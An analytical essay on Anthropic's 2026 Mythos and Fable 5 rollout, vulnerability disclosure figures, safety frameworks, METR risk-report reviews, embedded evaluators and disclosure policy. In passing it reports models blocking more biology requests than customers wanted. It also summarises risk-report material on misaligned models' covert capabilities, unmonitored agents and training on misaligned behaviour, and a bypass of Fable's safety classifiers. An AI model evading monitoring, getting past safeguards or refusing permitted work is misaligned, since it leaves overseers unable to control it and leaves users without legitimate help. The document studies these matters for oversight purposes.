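Anthropic also seems to have overestimated how serious the flaws were. In April, its contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. By 22 May, reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 open-source flaws that the model rated high or critical, and confirmed that rating for 62%. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger nearly five months after the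 launch. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity categories and the maintainers put 51.3% there. The samples and measures differ, but agreement weakened as the number of cases grew and the reviewers became more independent.

The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had a similar experience. Of the five flaws Mythos reported in it, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability. Garrity still considers AI tools extremely useful for this work, but found that Anthropic's figures were inconsistent. For instance, its dashboard listed 421 flaws as patched, while its ledger listed 202.

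So Altman's charge is wrong if he meant that Anthropic made the danger up. Mythos was a real advance, and most of the flaws that reviewers checked were real. But the first numbers led people to overestimate how many critical flaws Anthropic had found, and nobody outside the company could correct those numbers for weeks.

### Who acted on the warning?

Many of the people best able to address the danger knew of it before the public did. Some partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks when Anthropic announced it. Anthropic had also been discussing the model with US officials, and Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly questioned AI executives about security before the launch. In the following days, Platformer relayed reports that the Trump administration was urging Wall Street banks to test the model and that British financial regulators were rushing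 to assess it.

The table lists the main responses and whether Anthropic could have got them by private warning alone.

| Response | Date | Would a private warning have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Partners search their own software for flaws | From several weeks before 7 April | Yes |
| Senior US officials question AI executives | Before 7 April | Yes |
| US officials urge banks to test Mythos, and UK regulators assess the risk | By mid-April | Probably |
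| Organizations without Mythos check their code using ordinary models | By 22 May | Mostly not |
| US executive order on AI innovation and security | 2 June | Possibly |
| OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to approved customers at the government's request | Late June | Possibly |

Partners got quick results without needing a press campaign to get started. By 22 May, when Anthropic published its second post called *Project Glasswing* (2026), they had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own software. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

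Publicity mattered more to organizations that weren't on the list. Anthropic reported that many of them had begun checking their own code with publicly available models. It also launched a product for this, Claude Security, and in three weeks business customers used it with Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Some customers would have bought the tool without hearing of Mythos. Still, this was probably the most useful result that a private warning could not have produced. It is also the clearest example of the warning helping Anthropic sell a product.

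Volunteers who maintain open-source software benefited less from the announcement. By 22 May Anthropic had told maintainers about 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). It considered about 530 of these serious, and maintainers had patched 75 of those. Each serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Maintainers were already struggling with many poor AI-written bug reports, and more public alarm would not have given them more time to fix flaws.

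The executive order is harder to attribute to the announcement. Anthropic says it worked with the government on the approach for about ten weeks, until the end of June, so the work began roughly two weeks after the announcement. Private briefings would have given officials the same facts, but by then voters, banks and Congress had also heard about Mythos, and an administration usually moves faster on a danger that people are asking about.

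An unannounced programme might not have stayed secret for long. Fortune had found out about the model before the programme began, and by June access had spread to several hundred organizations, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*. If the programme had leaked, those who hadn't been invited would have learned from rumours that a dangerous model existed, without the advice on defending themselves.

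The announcement doesn't seem to have sped up rivals' models much, at least at first. The AI Security Institute was already comparing GPT-5.5 with Mythos five weeks after the announcement, so OpenAI must have done most of the work on GPT-5.5 before April. By June, according to Axios, OpenAI was also limiting its strongest hacking tools to vetted security researchers, governments and companies. It may have copied Anthropic or reached the same decision independently. The effect on later models is unknown. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported at the end of June that China was getting closer to a competitor to Mythos. After the announcement, a Chinese company that had doubted such a model was possible no longer had any reason to doubt it.

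### Fable 5 goes on sale, and off again

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview. It gave its existing partners Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same model. When a user asks Fable for help with something risky in fields such as hacking or biology, smaller AI systems called classifiers block the request and usually pass it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said at least 95% of sessions never triggered a block. Fable cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, well under half the price of Mythos Preview.

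The timing of the release looked odd. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had strong enough safeguards for a model like Mythos. It released one 18 days later, just over a week after filing draft paperwork to sell shares. Anthropic says that it moved staff from other teams in the month before launch and doubled the number of people working on safeguards. That explanation is compatible with pressure from the share sale, since a company that wants to go public has a strong reason to finish its safeguards quickly, but nobody has shown that the sale determined the release date.

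On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched off both models for everyone. The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify some flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the bypass was narrow and that applying the same standard across the industry would halt new releases.

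Anthropic later found that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. It trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests. The Commerce Department let selected partners regain access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, as Fortune (2026) reported, and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. By then OpenAI had also restricted GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

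Anthropic's own warnings may have made the order more likely, though no official appears to have given them as the reason. For two months the company had told officials and the public that a model of this kind was too dangerous to release without very strong safeguards, so a report that someone had bypassed them was bound to alarm people, even if the flaws involved were minor. If the warnings did contribute to the order, they cost Anthropic more than two weeks of sales of its best model, which is a reason to doubt that they were a marketing campaign. The order would also show that a company can't control how a government acts on its warnings.

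### What did the two months buy?

The delay led to fewer repairs than the announcement implied. The software industry normally allows 90 days to fix a single reported flaw before publishing it, and Anthropic waited 63 days with thousands of flaws outstanding. In early June, VulnCheck, Garrity's company, found only 27 fixed flaws in the public ledger. The ledger undercounts repairs because it excludes what partners fixed in their own products and Anthropic rarely updated it. But even by Anthropic's figures, most of the open-source flaws it had found were still unfixed when Fable went on sale.

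Withholding Mythos did give Anthropic time to develop safeguards, which probably mattered more. If Fable's classifiers work, the public can't easily use the model to exploit unpatched flaws, so defenders can keep patching until somebody releases an equally capable model without such protection. By the estimate given earlier, open-weight models have recently been six or seven months behind on hacking skills, which suggests that defenders had at least until the autumn. When the controls ended, Anthropic reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. It added that US government testers agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* accepted that the cautious rollout was justified, but noted that people can always find ways round a public model's guardrails.

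Amodei has called holding Mythos back commercially costly. That is very likely true, though the cost is hard to estimate. Anthropic's revenue still more than doubled in the second quarter, when Fable was on sale for only about three days. Dresser also claimed that Anthropic hadn't bought enough computing power, and if she was right, it couldn't have served many Mythos customers without taking capacity away from its other products. Withholding the model also had one commercial advantage, which was that competitors couldn't train on its answers. US agencies say Moonshot soon trained on answers from Fable 5.

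Early access mainly benefited large American companies. Google and Microsoft could fix their own products first, and as AI developers they also got a close look at a competitor's best model. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security, so they could offer customers protection that smaller firms could not match. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners. Dresser's complaint about elites is partly justified, although billions of people use these companies' software and benefit when it gets safer. Anthropic has since widened access, and in October it opened a three-level programme that any qualifying security team can apply to.

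Anthropic had the model longer than anyone, and its staff used Mythos extensively in their daily work from late February, 105 days before the public could buy anything similar. They judged it nowhere near replacing the company's senior researchers, but it was still the best coding agent they had ever had. The delay held back Anthropic's customers and sales, but it didn't stop the company from using Mythos to build the next model.

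## Do published safety frameworks and risk reports set norms that rivals follow?

Rivals have followed some of the norms that Anthropic set with its safety framework and risk reports, but governments and outside evaluators probably did as much to spread them. Companies also seem to have copied one another's loopholes. This matters for publicity because Anthropic's main argument for being a prominent, leading company is that others will copy its behavior.

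### How a race to the top should work

In November 2026, Amodei described how recruiting can spread a responsible practice to rivals. When an engineer with several job offers chooses Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks the engineer to tell the other companies why. After a few recruits have done this, he wrote, those companies almost always "become much more interested" in the practice. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He also expects rivals to adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and he expects detailed risk analyses to help the public oversee AI companies.

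Competition for staff should work best at spreading safety practices that are cheap and easy to see. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company loses recruits worth $50 million a year because no outsider reviews its models. If a review costs $10 million, the company will probably pay for one. If the recruits want it to stop training for six months, at a cost of billions, it will accept losing them. The company may also find that a superficial review satisfies most recruits, so rivals may copy the form of a practice without much of its substance.

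Recruits can reward a safety practice only if they hear about it, but they don't also need to hear about capability advances, such as a thousand agents building an operating system. Capability matters to Amodei's "race to the top" argument because he thinks a leading company has more influence on the others, though he admits that leading also speeds up the field. He added in a footnote that the race to the top still works for a company that isn't leading, but less powerfully.

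The case for leading depends heavily on how much influence over safety a company loses by falling behind. If a company in third place had 80% of the leader's influence, Anthropic could fall back a little and lose hardly any. If it had 10%, the case for leading would be much stronger. Nobody seems to have measured this, and Amodei's evidence is mainly his own experience of hiring. A rival's interest in a practice also doesn't mean it has adopted it.

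### Who copied the RSP?

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023. It set out AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level described what a model could do and the safeguards it would need. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities required stronger safeguards than it had in place.

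OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework 90 days later, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Under both frameworks, the company names some dangerous capabilities, tests its models for them and ties the results to safeguards. Four days after DeepMind's announcement, 16 companies at an AI summit in Seoul, including the Chinese company Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), promised to publish their own frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. The 16 companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set, so Anthropic's pledge to pause had become an international norm, on paper, in eight months.

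Several companies missed the February deadline, but at least a dozen developers have now published a framework. The frameworks overlap, and METR keeps a catalogue of their common elements, which it updated in December 2025.

Anthropic published first, but METR, then called ARC Evals, had helped develop the idea and published a general case for such policies a week after the RSP came out. The British government had also asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies before its November 2023 summit, and OpenAI said that October that it was working on one. If Anthropic had published nothing, OpenAI's framework might have come out a few months later, or at about the same time with vaguer thresholds. DeepMind's timing suggests it had the Seoul summit in mind. Governments therefore look like a bigger influence than recruits, though they would have found it harder to ask for frameworks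 without a working example.

Anthropic has copied its rivals too. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, building on the model cards that Google researchers had proposed several years earlier, and Anthropic's long system cards follow the same practice.

Events in 2025 give some idea of whether companies copied the safeguards or only the documents. On 22 May, Anthropic used its third safety level for the first time when it released Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make dangerous weapons. On 17 July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent with extra safeguards, treating it as highly capable in biology under its own framework. In early August, Google warned that one of its Gemini models might be close to a similar threshold.

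The three companies' models had reached a similar level at about the same time, which could explain this without imitation. OpenAI had written in February that its models were on the cusp of helping novices in this way, so it didn't need Anthropic's example to anticipate the problem. The frameworks may still have made a difference, because each company had already said in public what it would do when its models reached this level, and staying silent would have been embarrassing.

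### Weaker promises spread too

The RSP always had exceptions, and they grew. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen it substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024, Anthropic added in a footnote that it might lower its safeguards if an ordinary competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's contribution to the total risk would then be small. It would also admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act.

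DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that whether it followed its framework might depend on whether other companies adopted similar rules. In April, OpenAI said it could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Within about six months, all three leading developers had made their promises depend partly on how the others behaved. They may not have copied one another, since they all faced the same commercial pressure. Either way, the least careful company can release the others from their commitments.

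The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), adopted in February 2026, dropped the company's promise to pause development unilaterally. It separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still said it would delay development, roughly if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In place of the old pledge, it promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of its safety goals. It grades its own progress toward those goals and doesn't treat them as binding.

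Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. A single company might not be able to build some of the safeguards planned for stronger models, such as security good enough to stop a determined government from stealing them. Governments had done less than Anthropic hoped. Anthropic also argued that if only careful developers paused, the others would determine how fast AI advanced.

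These arguments are reasonable, but they don't fit well with the idea of a race to the top. Anthropic had made a demanding promise so that rivals would match it, but after two and a half years it concluded that it couldn't rely on them to do so. The change also seems hard to reconcile with the promise the company signed in Seoul not to develop a model with intolerable risks, because that promise did not depend on anyone's position in a race.

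In October, Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, included the new RSP in a list of nine complaints about Anthropic. In a long reply recounted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled three of the nine matters better, but defended the RSP changes as necessary for flexibility. The pretraining delay a month later gives him some support, because Anthropic slowed down without any rule forcing it to. Still, a rival or a government can't plan around a decision that Anthropic's leaders may or may not make next time, as it could around a rule.

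### What the risk reports reveal

In a risk report, Anthropic has to explain what its models can do, how those abilities could lead to a catastrophe, and why it thinks its safeguards are enough, which means disclosing a good deal about dangerous capabilities. Risk reporting gives the company no reason to publish a table comparing its models' coding scores with Google's, which is a marketing decision.

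Anthropic tried out the risk report format before it had to. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed whether the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. They judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible", and published the report with an internal review and a review by METR.

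By August 2026 the argument had become much more elaborate. To show that misaligned models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, Anthropic first argued that they probably lacked strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. It then argued that the misbehaviour it knew about would do little damage, and that a model was very unlikely to be severely misaligned throughout without Anthropic knowing. It based this last claim on experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, and tests of the current ones. Finally, it argued that monitoring and security would probably limit the harm if something went wrong anyway. The report also includes Claude's own review of the assessment.

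The same document describes embarrassing episodes. Those Mowshowitz discusses include agents that ran without monitoring or restrictions despite having access to sensitive resources, and a production training run that trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour. Anthropic had also let its grading process put pressure on models' written reasoning, which may teach a model to make that reasoning look good. Unlike launch posts, such reports are unlikely to attract customers, but they help other developers avoid the same mistakes.

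### What METR concluded, and what readers couldn't see

METR has reviewed these reports from the start and has not always agreed with them. Anthropic's February 2026 report claimed that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR didn't think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

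In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August argument. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic damage. They put much less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one.

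METR accepted the conclusion largely because of the first step, which gets weaker as models improve. Mythos 5.2, which has stronger covert capabilities, came out three weeks after the review.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked from the internal version of the report. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public August report would therefore have been too reassured about the monitoring. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the publication process.

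Two weeks later METR published a much deeper investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic let METR interview staff and gave it data on pretraining, reinforcement learning, the computing power used for each, benchmark scores of internal models and forecasts for a future one. METR's estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up came from this investigation, and compares recent progress with progress between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

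Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still give its main conclusions about risk and say that important evidence was missing, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But readers couldn't check some of the reasoning, such as that on bottlenecks, because the analysis was left out.

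Anthropic's explanation shows that it treats some facts about its progress as information hazards, and the kinds it withholds are plausible ones. Data on which parts of training are improving fastest could help a rival decide where to invest. The conclusion alone is less useful to a company like OpenAI or Google, which can measure how much its own agents help, but it was news to the public. Mowshowitz noted that it surprised many people, including some at METR, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up this year of only 1.15 to 1.3 times.

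The findings also raised doubts about Anthropic's own thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but said they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. Ajeya Cotra of METR, commenting on her colleagues' work, went further and thought Anthropic had already passed the point its RSP calls dramatic acceleration. Anthropic had revised its threshold for automated research between one risk report and the next. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold, but an outside opinion is very valuable when the same company writes the threshold and judges whether its models have crossed it.

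Mowshowitz endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let lawmakers read the full evidence without releasing it to the public or to rivals.

### Evaluators inside the company

The clearest case of a rival matching Anthropic involves embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Amodei promised to bring them into Anthropic when he called for a slowdown on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI that day.

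The two companies have carried it out differently. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR staff employee-like access. Six of them received company equipment and workspace and could use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), though Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz praised the choice of partners and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this, but found that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. He hoped OpenAI would use it as a step toward that access.

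This is roughly what we would expect if competition spreads the form of a practice first. Altman made his promise within hours, and a partial version took about nine weeks. Recruits can't have prompted the promise, since no candidate had time to turn down a job at OpenAI over embedded evaluators on the day of the announcement. Publicity for the pledge probably prompted it, along with the alarm that followed the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI presented the scheme as part of a White House accord on superintelligence, in which companies had agreed to work with outside auditors or evaluators, so the government also contributed to this norm.

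Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why the level of access matters. Like METR, Apollo objects to testing models only just before release. It adds that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Testing at that stage also reveals little about whether a company monitors all its internal agents or how it reacts when one misbehaves. Apollo hopes to work as an embedded evaluator itself, so it isn't a neutral judge.

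Anthropic has also hired the consulting company Accenture, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic has said that evaluators should be independent of the company they assess. But Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, including Claude, so it has less reason than METR to publish findings that would frighten those businesses.

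An evaluator can also spread a practice without any company going first. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot study, organized by METR, of the risk from agents working inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the study. Except where noted in the report, METR had no important redacted evidence to warn readers about. All four companies accepted similar scrutiny at once, so none had the usual worry about being the only one to open up.

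### What the law now requires

Several governments have made parts of these voluntary practices compulsory. The New York and Illinois laws don't take effect until the start of 2027.

| Law | In force | Main disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | A public safety framework, a public report with each new frontier model, and serious incidents reported to the state within 15 days |
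| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | A public safety framework, and serious incidents reported to the state within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | August 2025 | A framework and a report on each of the riskiest models for the EU's AI Office, with summaries for the public where needed |

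The code of practice is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a developer to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois audit requirement as the first of its kind in any state.

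SB 53 is the best evidence that a voluntary norm can last. California largely required what the leading developers were already doing, which made it harder for them to call the law unworkable. Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role in passing it when AI regulation was unpopular, and that it argued for a stronger version. The law also applies to companies that break their voluntary commitments. When Google was late with its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was bound only by a voluntary pledge. Under SB 53, a developer must publish its report by the time it deploys the model.

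But once a company must obey its published framework, it has a reason to put less in it. Calvin complained that Anthropic was the first to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its RSP, with no binding provisions on the internal use of models. Amodei again cited the need for flexibility. He has a point, since a company that risks a fine for missing an ambitious safety goal may stop setting such goals. But the separate framework means that the law enforces less than a reader of the RSP might think.

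Mandatory disclosure weakens a common argument for voluntary publicity, that without it the public would not hear about dangerous capabilities. Californians who want to know whether a new agent can help build a weapon can now look for the developer's summary of its risk assessment. Anthropic could launch its next model with only that summary, a price and a short description, and still comply with state law. These laws do not require demonstrations, comparisons with rivals, or forecasts of a $30 trillion market.

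The laws don't replace the voluntary risk reports, though. Much of the most important information in 2026 concerned unreleased models and the speed of research inside Anthropic. SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, but they send summaries to state officials, not to the public. Companies can also redact trade secrets, but they have to describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. METR's estimate that progress had doubled became public only because Anthropic let METR investigate and publish.

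Amodei now wants federal legislation that includes risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and some way to pace frontier development. If Congress passed it, rivals would have to do much of what Anthropic now does alone. But a draft Anthropic bill that leaked in October would have required considerably less and overridden significant parts of state law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, who said that the draft put ideas Anthropic had promoted for months into legal language and left out some things the company wanted. Mowshowitz replied that people circulate a bill to show what they are asking for. Amodei later described the episode as one the company could have handled better.

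### Can rivals trust a company that wants to stay ahead?

Shaya Zarkesh worked at Anthropic from October 2024 until about August 2026, first training models to use computers and later leading a research infrastructure team. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) argues that the company's good intentions make it easier to justify giving up a safety principle that might lose it the lead, because staff who believe Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead.

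He thinks this explains how the company's strategy changed. It began by doubting whether to do capabilities research, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and finally came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable. Whether Anthropic ever promised not to advance the frontier is a separate dispute. He also lists safety policies that he believes gave way to competition. These include the pledge to pause and a decision, which Anthropic later reversed, to stop offering zero data retention, under which Anthropic keeps no record of what business customers send to Claude.

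Zarkesh is most worried about trust. Anthropic justifies its speed partly by saying that others can't be trusted to lead, so it has an incentive to keep a low opinion of rivals such as OpenAI. Thinking better of them would make its own acceleration harder to defend. But an agreement to slow down would require trust, because it would depend on judgement calls even with outside evaluators, and each company would have to believe that the others were keeping to the spirit of the agreement. He calls OpenAI's decision to publish its pretraining loss "a true olive branch", though he acknowledges that a limit based on that measure might suit OpenAI commercially.

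A company's effort to lead can therefore undermine the cooperation its example is supposed to encourage. Calvin's list includes some evidence of this, a comment from Anthropic after the White House accord that "you can't do safety from second place". A rival that reads this has little reason to expect Anthropic to accept a deal that would put it second. The comment also contradicts Amodei's own footnote that a company can influence the others without leading.

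Zarkesh's explanation is harder to prove. Anthropic might distrust its competitors because of how they have behaved, and the companies also have commercial reasons to avoid binding themselves. He saw the company from inside but left unhappy, and someone who stayed might have noticed different things. His letter also gives Anthropic substantial credit for publishing alignment research, working on regulation, embedding evaluators, and moving capabilities researchers to safety.

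In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) judges Anthropic by its leaders' own beliefs. They accept a sizable chance that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity, and say they can't stop the race but can run it more safely. Soares isn't sure whether that excuse works, but he argues that anyone who takes on such a project has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that supposedly force it on them. He complains that when the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject. If that account is fair, it counts against a company whose theory relies on informing the public.

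Amodei's reply to Calvin is the fullest defence of Anthropic's record. He listed things the company had done in the past year that helped safety but hurt its business: it supported SB 53, blocked more biology requests than customers liked, held back Mythos, refused to sell to companies based in China, and came into conflict with the US Department of War. It also recently gave 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz agreed that these decisions hurt the company and didn't think any of them was a scheme, although he suspected that circumstances had forced some of them. Overall, he thought a company can be the best available and still not be good enough.

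The list is good evidence that Anthropic means what it says. It is more mixed evidence for a race to the top, because that theory is about what rivals do next. OpenAI restricted its strongest hacking tools after Anthropic held back Mythos, and it has begun to let evaluators in. But Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has stopped supporting export controls on AI chips, while Anthropic still backs them. Anthropic's stance on export controls has hurt it somewhat, and its main competitor hasn't followed its example.

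In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) is critical of the company's strategy but believes Anthropic has probably made some competitors' safety practices better than they would otherwise have been. CA23 also believes commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. CA23 thinks Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it can control, after which it would pause, use its lead for alignment research and then press on. CA23 considers this deeply flawed, partly because Anthropic looks unlikely to have even a month's lead.

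Anthropic's example seems to have brought forward both safety frameworks and embedded evaluators, perhaps by months, and it gave governments something specific to require. Anthropic set this example by publishing rules, admitting failures and inviting outsiders in, all of which a competitor could copy without learning anything about how to build a better agent.

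## Which findings should be announced, delayed, shared privately or withheld?

Safety-focused developers should usually announce what their agents can do and how they fail, but withhold the methods that made the agents better. If they find a flaw that attackers could exploit, they should share it only privately until defenders have a fix. These rules are hard to apply when a hint is enough for others to work out the rest, and they do little good if nobody uses the extra time that secrecy provides.

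### What makes true information dangerous

In *Information Hazards* (2011), Bostrom sorted dangerous truths partly by the form in which they spread. A data hazard is a specific detail, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard can do harm without details, like the idea that nuclear fission might make a bomb. An attention hazard comes from pointing people to something they could already have known. An agent's scaffold code is data, while the news that a thousand agents can work together for a week is an idea. A promotional video of those agents may be mostly an attention hazard, so a launch campaign can do harm even if engineers at other companies learn nothing from it.

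Bostrom applied similar reasoning to AI in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thought openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly good in the short and long run. But he thought openness about source code and science, and possibly about capabilities, could narrow the gap between developers just as advanced AI arrived, leaving the leader less time to make its system safe. His greater uncertainty about capabilities seems right, because a rival can't learn how to match a benchmark score from the score alone.

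In 2020 Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. The answer depends on whether attackers would have learned the same thing anyway and whether they have the skill to use it. It also depends on whether defenders have the resources to look for a fix, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to spread. Publishing software flaws often helps defenders, because one team can write a patch and millions of people can install it. Shevlane and Dafoe warned against assuming that the same holds for AI, since some misuse of AI exploits people and institutions, whose weaknesses are much harder to fix.

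Knowledge of how to build better agents differs even more from a software flaw. No patch can stop a rival from using it to coordinate a thousand agents. The closest equivalent is a new safeguard or law, which may take years, while the rival can use the knowledge immediately. The knowledge also loses its value as competitors catch up, which has recently taken months. A company can therefore publish an old method at little risk, whereas an old software flaw stays dangerous as long as people run the unpatched version.

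### Between full publicity and silence

*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues) points out that developers can choose what to disclose, to whom and when. The table compares the main options.

| Option | What it protects | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the result without the method | The recipe | Outsiders can't fully check the claim | Rivals work out the method once they know it exists |
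| Delay publication | Time for fixes and safeguards | The public prepares later | The news leaks, or nobody uses the time |
| Tell a government privately | Details that attackers want | Everyone else can neither prepare nor object | Officials do nothing, or make demands in secret |
| Tell rivals privately | The rivals' users, if the finding is a danger | Part of the developer's lead | Rivals treat a warning as a suggestion |
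| Give access to vetted users | A tool that attackers want | Sales, and fairness to those left out | A vetted user is careless or loses an account |
| Publish through an independent evaluator | Confidential evidence | Staff time and control of the message | The developer redacts the evidence that matters most |
| Announce without promotion | Calm among investors and rivals | Some customers and recruits | Journalists and customers do the promoting |

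Publishing a result without its method works best when outsiders can test the result. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that anyone can check a complete attack on a signature scheme by testing whether it signs messages they choose. A claim to have sped up an attack slightly is harder to check. Even a computer-verified proof may prove the wrong thing if the theorem is misstated. Similarly, a developer could let METR set tasks for an unreleased agent and report the results without describing the scaffold. It would be harder to show that a new training method had improved the agent.

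Wasil and colleagues note in favour of delay that a company can publish a secret later but can't take back something it has published. This is a good reason to wait when a finding is new and poorly understood. But the company can't undo the effects of waiting either. A bank that hears of a danger in June has lost the weeks in April and May when it could have prepared.

A developer should share some safety findings privately with rivals, even though they are the people from whom it most wants to keep its methods. In March 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft agreed to share information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. According to *On closed-door AI safety research*, the agreement covers threats, vulnerabilities and "capability advances unique to frontier AI". It doesn't appear to cover the safeguards a company develops in response, and its public description doesn't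 make clear how binding it is. A company that learned its agents could escape a common type of test environment should tell its rivals quickly, since they probably use similar environments. The case for telling them about a more efficient way to train agents is much weaker.

Announcing without promotion is the only option in the table that affects only publicity. It resembles Karnofsky's advice to avoid flashy demos, and it would be the easiest to adopt. Vetted access, which Anthropic chose for Mythos, takes far more work.

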